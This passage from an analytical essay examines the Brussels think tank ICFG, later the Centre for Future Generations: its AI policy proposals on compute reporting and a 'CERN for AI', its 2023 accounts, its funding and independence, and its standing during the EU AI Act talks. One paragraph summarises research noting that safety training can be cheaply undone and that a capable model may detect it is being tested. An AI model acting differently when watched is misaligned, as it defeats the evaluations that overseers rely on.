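Juijn's own forecast about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, is an example of what such a unit could have offered. In mid-2024 agents were fragile and worked only in narrow areas, but Juijn thought highly capable ones might arrive "within the next few years". By December 2025, according to Negele and colleagues, agents could restructure entire codebases, though Anthropic's Claude still couldn't reliably run a small vending machine business. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Juijn had suggested that, because of agents, the EU might have to move some duties from companies that build applications to the developers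 of the underlying models.

### Watching the largest training runs

Juijn's last recommendation was for governments to tell each other about the largest computing clusters and training runs. The EU and the United States would start, and other G7 countries could join later. Owners would report any cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP per second and very fast internal connections. Developers would report planned or ongoing training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Including runs done purely for research would close the gap behind the theft scenario.

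A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so a reportable run would take several weeks on about 50,000 H100s. Few companies could build a cluster that size, and it would be difficult to hide. Juijn did not want governments to track individual chips, and suggested using EuroHPC's machines to work out common rules for counting compute.

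The plan depended on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, the source of both thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and without American reporting the EU would see very little of the world's frontier training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also argued that compute is a practical basis for checking on developers, because so few companies make the chips.

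### No science of safe AI

Juijn's third tier relied on evaluators being able to tell whether a developer's safety methods were good enough. Later in 2024, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argued in *We have no science of safe AI* that nobody could yet do this.

ICFG borrowed a framework from the safety standards for car electronics, which rates a risk by its severity, its likelihood and how far the user can control it. It thought the severity could be enormous for advanced AI, and that nobody could reliably estimate the likelihood or the user's control. It also argued that safety standards should depend on what a model can do, whatever people use it for. For example, if a drone built for family photos can also carry a heavy payload, regulators should treat it like any other drone with that capability.

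Janků and colleagues then looked at the three most common safety techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to prefer acceptable behaviour. This training suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, and someone with access to the model can undo it for as little as $200. Evaluations test for dangerous abilities, but they cover only some of the ways a model might show them, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but so far they can identify features only after those features have appeared in a trained model. These limits are a strong argument against guarantees of safety but a weaker one against using the techniques together, since one technique may catch a flaw that another misses.

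The section on money is much less careful. According to one chart, pharmaceutical companies spend 45 times more than AI companies on safety. That figure comes from dividing the 90% of drug research budgets spent on safety by the 2% of published AI papers that concern safety. The two percentages aren't comparable, and the 90% includes clinical trials, which also test whether a drug works. The report also says that philanthropists spend $1 on making AI safer for every $250 of commercial spending on making it more powerful, which leaves out any safety spending by the companies themselves. Safety research may well have been badly underfunded, but these figures don't measure by how much.

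Janků and colleagues made a better point about "safety washing", or presenting progress in general capability as progress on safety. They cited a study which found that about half of commonly used safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the correlation was 81%. A company could therefore report a better safety score just because it had built a more capable model.

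The report recommended public research funding, a duty on developers to set aside resources for safety, and legal liability for harm. It also suggested "red lines" for systems that nobody should build, such as those capable of long-horizon planning. Ruling out such planning would be hard to reconcile with Juijn's hope that agents could revitalise European economies, since agents that can't plan ahead have limited use.

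### A CERN for AI

ICFG's most ambitious proposal, *CERN for AI* by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, came out on 4 September 2024. According to the Centre for Future Generations' press release (2024), von der Leyen had promised in July a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. *CERN for AI* sets out what such an institution would need.

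ICFG proposed one main research site and up to five computing campuses, with about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips in total. The estimated cost was €30–35 billion over three years, including €13 billion for the chips. That is €10–12 billion a year, not far below the average annual budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. ICFG suggested funding the project through joint borrowing by member states, or by pooling money from governments and companies.

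A few months earlier, Juijn had advised the EU against training rivals to the leading models. The two positions are compatible, because Juijn had said that catching up was nearly impossible "without much larger funding", which the new institution would have. The institution was also meant to avoid copying the American companies. It would run between three and ten research programmes on less popular approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems mathematically proven to stay within set limits.

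The paper called a large investment "the conservative option", because a small one would produce inferior models that few people would use. Its graph of investment against returns uses invented numbers for illustration, so the graph doesn't support the claim. The paper also said the EU could rent out the chips if the research failed. That would recover some of the money, but chips lose value quickly, and the paper itself gave older chips as one reason EuroHPC was so far behind.

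A public laboratory training frontier models would face the same risk of theft that Juijn had described for private ones. Under the proposal, most of the research would be open, but advanced models and other sensitive work would have security meant to stop criminal syndicates and, in places, leading state hackers. The proposal left room for stricter security if improving models required it.

The InvestAI funding announced in 2025 was smaller than ICFG's estimate, and how a joint institution would work remained unsettled. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article in Science|Business, argued that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of CERN, which brings its people, money and equipment together in one place. The Centre for Future Generations' follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI*, proposed a legal form under the EU treaties and initial membership for European countries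 and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

The idea is still the core of the AI programme in the Centre for Future Generations' 2026–2028 plan, approved in November 2025, but the emphasis has changed. In 2024 ICFG presented the project largely as a way for Europe to catch up economically and depend less on foreign technology. The new plan describes an institute to lead "potentially dangerous frontier AI research" under democratic and international oversight.

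## Staff, funding and standing in Brussels

ICFG's income was €2.66 million in 2023, the year before it proposed an AI laboratory costing €30–35 billion. Most of that income probably came from a single foundation, which ICFG's founder was chairing by 2025.

### The people

The International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) consisted of two legal bodies, a Dutch foundation and a Belgian association. In its governance plan of September 2023, ICFG named three members of the Dutch board: Steven Schuurman as chair, Cressida Pollock as secretary and the academic Ian Goldin as treasurer. Each had one vote, so Pollock and Goldin could in principle outvote Schuurman. The Belgian board consisted only of the Dutch foundation, for which Schuurman acted, and his co-founder Laurens de Groot.

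Under the plan, board members took the lead in choosing ICFG's goals and projects. A managing director would carry them out and could sign alone for up to €50,000. ICFG described this post in the future tense and did not name anyone who held it. It was also still looking for advisory board members.

It is unclear who led or staffed the AI programme that autumn. The governance plan lists no AI staff, and Pawel Swieboda, whose arrival ICFG announced the same month, led the neurotechnology work. Daan Juijn and Max Reddel wrote or co-wrote ICFG's AI reports in 2024, but they may have joined after the 2023 essay.

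### The 2023 accounts

The Dreamery Foundation, a Dutch charity, promised ICFG €2 million a year for ICFG's first five years. According to its policy plan, *Beleidsplan 2026-2028* (2025), Dreamery received €5 million a year in its own first five years and put a fifth of that into an endowment. The pledge to ICFG equalled half of the remaining €4 million a year, which was available for grants and reserves.

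In its 2025 policy plan, the Centre for Future Generations also named the Tanka Foundation as a seed funder, but didn't say when Tanka began giving. If Dreamery paid its full pledge in 2023, it provided three-quarters of ICFG's income that year. Tanka may have supplied the remaining €660,000, but the accounts don't list donors.

The figures below come from the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 accounts, published on the standard form for Dutch charities (*Standaardformulier publicatieplicht Fondswervende instellingen*). The form also gives figures for 2023.

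| Dutch foundation, 2023 | Euros |
|---|---|
| Income, all from other non-profit bodies | 2,660,000 |
| Gifts | 841,558 |
| Management and administration | 626,080 |
| Lobbying and advocacy | 417,386 |
| Fundraising | 77,478 |
| Total spending | 1,962,502 |
| Surplus | 697,498 |

The total includes €636,609 in personnel costs, which the form does not break down by line.

ICFG's lobbying figure probably doesn't measure its effort to influence laws such as the AI Act. Lobbying and administration together came to €1,043,466 in 2023, and the lobbying line is 40% of that to the nearest euro. The same is true in 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that the foundation pools its running costs and assigns 40% of them to lobbying by a fixed rule. It also left the form's research line empty, which would be odd for a think tank if the lines reflected how staff spent their time. In a note on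 the form, the foundation explains that it exists mainly for research and advocacy and that its staff do both.

The biggest item is gifts, and the form doesn't name the recipients. The Belgian association is a likely recipient. CFG explained in its 2025 plan that the association employs staff and that the Dutch foundation funds this through donations. If the same arrangement applied in 2023, some of the €841,558 went on salaries in Brussels, and the Dutch personnel figure excludes those staff. *Information about CFG*, an entry on the commercial registry site Companyweb, lists 10.9 full-time equivalent staff at the association in 2024 but gives no figure for 2023.

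The accounts also combine spending on AI with spending on neurotechnology, climate engineering and ICFG's other work, so they do not show how much it spent on the AI Act. The amount was probably less than €2 million, since all the programmes together cost the foundation less than that, but it could have been higher if the Belgian association had other income.

ICFG lacked people and time during the AI Act negotiations, but not money. Even in its 2024 accounts, the foundation described itself as in a "build-up phase" and still recruiting. It ended 2023 with €3.9 million in reserves, almost two years' spending at that year's rate, and must have had about €3.2 million of this before the year began. Income then rose to €3.73 million in 2024 and €5.42 million in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Standard form publication requirement Fundraising institutions (ANBI)*, but spending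 rose faster, to €4.80 million and €7.12 million, leaving a deficit in both years.

### How independent was it?

To keep its funders from deciding its conclusions, ICFG had a policy that it would "not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants". This mattered in November 2023 because the opponents of binding rules on foundation models were companies and governments, and the policy meant that neither was paying for ICFG's essay. An organisation that relied on project grants from ministries would have had to think harder before criticising France, Germany and Italy in public.

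The rule did not address dependence on a private donor, however, and ICFG's position there was weak. Dreamery's policy plan of November 2025 lists a board of three members, with Schuurman as chair alongside de Groot and Clavis Family Services, a company that handles day-to-day management. Dreamery supports a project only if a majority of the board agrees, so Schuurman and de Groot, who founded ICFG, hold two of the three votes on whether to fund its successor. They also make the first selection of recipients, agree targets with them and check on progress. The board may have been different in 2023, but the two foundations were close in other ways too. Their statutory purposes are almost word for word the same, including the mention of future generations of "people and animals".

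ICFG was therefore not independent of Schuurman in any strong sense, and was closer to a founder's own project with two outsiders on the board. That doesn't mean anyone bought its conclusions. The more realistic worry is that ICFG never had to defend its choice of subjects to a funder who might disagree. An ordinary donor can ask an organisation why it works on quantum computing when the AI Act is about to be settled nearby, whereas Schuurman and de Groot would have been questioning their own choices.

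A five-year pledge and a large reserve let ICFG publish unpopular work without worrying about the next year's funding. Many think tanks with a dozen funders can't do this, because each funder wants its own report. ICFG still depended on its founder for money, but it was independent of almost everyone else.

The Centre for Future Generations' profile page *Steven Schuurman* describes him as best known for founding two open-source software companies, SpringSource and Elastic. His background raises a smaller question about industry influence, because a ban on corporate donations doesn't exclude personal money from the software business. But ICFG's essay asked for more legal duties on AI developers, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to favour the industry.

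CFG has since loosened the rule. Its 2025 plan refuses only "primary funding" from governments and corporations, and welcomes grants from research agencies and public institutions. In June 2025 it began work on a climate project with money from a British public agency, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A summary on its website, however, calls its funding "entirely philanthropic". The 2025 plan also says that CFG would like no single donor to provide most of its income, but expects that this "may take time", so one donor presumably still provided most of it then.

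### What standing did it have in 2023?

ICFG's standing with policymakers is harder to judge than its finances. Being on the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, is more a sign of intent than of standing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Financial information* gives its registration number but no date, so it doesn't show whether ICFG was on the register during the AI Act negotiations.

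We would learn more from records of meetings. The European Youth Forum, an established Brussels organisation, has been registered since January 2012 and has 47 Commission meetings on record, according to *European Youth Forum (YFJ)* on LobbyFacts, which republishes the register's data. The Future Society is a closer comparison because it works on AI governance. It discussed the implementation of the AI Act with the cabinet of Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager on 27 June 2024, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*.

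It is not known how many officials ICFG met in 2023 or how often the press mentioned it. LobbyFacts' *Agora Think Tanks gGmbH* explains that until the end of 2024 the Commission published only meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so a lack of recorded meetings would be weak evidence that ICFG met no officials. The staff who knew the AI Act's clauses best were mostly more junior, and a newcomer would have been more likely to meet one of them than a commissioner.

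Some indirect evidence suggests a low profile, including Rowan Emslie's remark about first impressions, written a year later. In the invitation to the December 2024 flagship event, the Centre for Future Generations, still using its old name, also introduced itself as "the newest independent think tank in Brussels", which is not how an organisation that people already know usually introduces itself.

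### The letters of November

Groups on every side wrote joint letters in the last weeks of the negotiations. On 23 November, about thirty digital industry organisations wrote to the negotiators, according to Agence Europe's *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023). They objected that the concept of a "high-impact" foundation model "cannot be measured and is not future-proof". The European AI Forum had made a similar complaint in October.

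The industry groups had an advantage regardless of the letter's quality, because several large governments already agreed with them and only needed encouragement to hold out.

On the other side, Atomium, a European non-profit for science, media and democracy, wrote to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy in a letter dated 26 November. Euronews (2023) quoted Atomium's warning that companies left to regulate themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns". Three days later, researchers, think tanks and civil society groups backed the Spanish presidency's tiered approach in a letter covered by the news site Euractiv.

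ICFG would most naturally have joined this last letter. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), the signatories wanted robust rules on foundation models, protection for small firms and resistance to lobbying by large technology companies. In its essay from the same weeks, ICFG asked for much the same, but its signature is unconfirmed. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, did sign, and it posted an extract as *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023).

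The extract also makes a better international argument than ICFG did. ICFG had seen a growing consensus, but the letter described the G7 code of conduct, the new British and American AI safety institutes and similar efforts as "non-regulatory". It concluded that Europe was in a unique position to pass an enforceable law, which is a good reason for the EU to act even if nobody else does.

A signature from ICFG would have shown that other groups knew it well enough to send it a draft, or that it knew them. It would have shown little about ICFG's influence, because officials know that a small organisation can add its name to a long list in an afternoon.

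Other non-profits had more to offer negotiators that autumn. The Future Society had estimated compliance costs, and the Future of Life Institute had argued in detail against self-regulation. ICFG's essay offered no new data or proposed wording for the Act.

### Does worry about catastrophe distort EU policy?

ICFG's outlook also exposed it to a more general criticism. Some people in AI policy think that groups focused on catastrophic risk draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative disasters and away from harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks*, a September 2026 commentary from CEPS, another Brussels think tank, describes the debate as increasingly divisive, with fears of losing control growing now that AI agents are in use.

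ICFG did belong to the camp under attack. It wrote in its governance plan that there are "no quick wins in the area of catastrophic and existential risk". Dreamery says it believes in the principles of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many of the movement's members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

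The critics can point to the final AI Act, which dropped the Parliament's bias checks for ordinary models and kept its heaviest requirements for the most powerful ones. This did little for people unfairly rejected by recruitment tools. It is plausible that the focus on the most dangerous models made it easier to give up the rules on the others.

But this fits poorly with what ICFG did in 2023. Its essay defended Article 28b, including the bias checks. The pressure to weaken the duties on ordinary models came from governments and companies that wanted fewer rules of any kind.

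On 8 December, the day before the deal, 70 civil society groups and 34 individuals campaigning on present harms published Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023), demanding that negotiators refuse to legalise dangerous and discriminatory police AI. They complained of pressure from "governments and security industry lobbyists". They might also have complained about lost time, because the dispute over foundation models took up weeks of a negotiation that had few to spare, but the three governments had started that dispute.

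The criticism has more force against ICFG's work in 2024. Juijn's proposed third tier would have applied to perhaps a handful of companies and would not have helped the rejected job applicant. ICFG could reply that other groups were already working on discrimination, while few in Brussels were thinking about the theft of a frontier model. That is a reasonable way for a small organisation to choose its subjects, but a less reassuring guide to what the EU should do first. This matters more as such organisations become more successful. In 2023 ICFG was too new for the problem to arise, and it is unclear whether any critic had it in mind.

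### Recognition came later

The endorsements CFG now displays came after 2023. In October 2025 On Think Tanks, which studies think tanks, included it in a peer-nominated list of "100 Think Tanks to Watch", alongside the much older Bruegel. In the introduction to the 2025 annual report, chief executive Thomas Lingard calls this the "Top 100", which makes it sound more like a ranking. By then CFG had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff and counted 97 media mentions in ten countries over the year.

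The same report quotes Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had walked out of the technical meeting in November 2023: "No one else is using foresight for digital policymaking—and we desperately need it." Zenner had inside knowledge of the AI Act negotiations, so his praise carries some weight, though CFG chose the quotation. His claim that no one else uses foresight can't be literally true, because CFG notes a few pages earlier that the European Commission's own foresight report referred to some of CFG's thinking on AI and jobs.

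In its 2025 policy plan, CFG says it helped get the "CERN for AI" idea onto the EU's agenda. But von der Leyen had raised the idea before ICFG wrote either of its reports on it, as CFG acknowledges in a caption in its annual report. CFG may well have helped keep the idea under discussion and make it more concrete.
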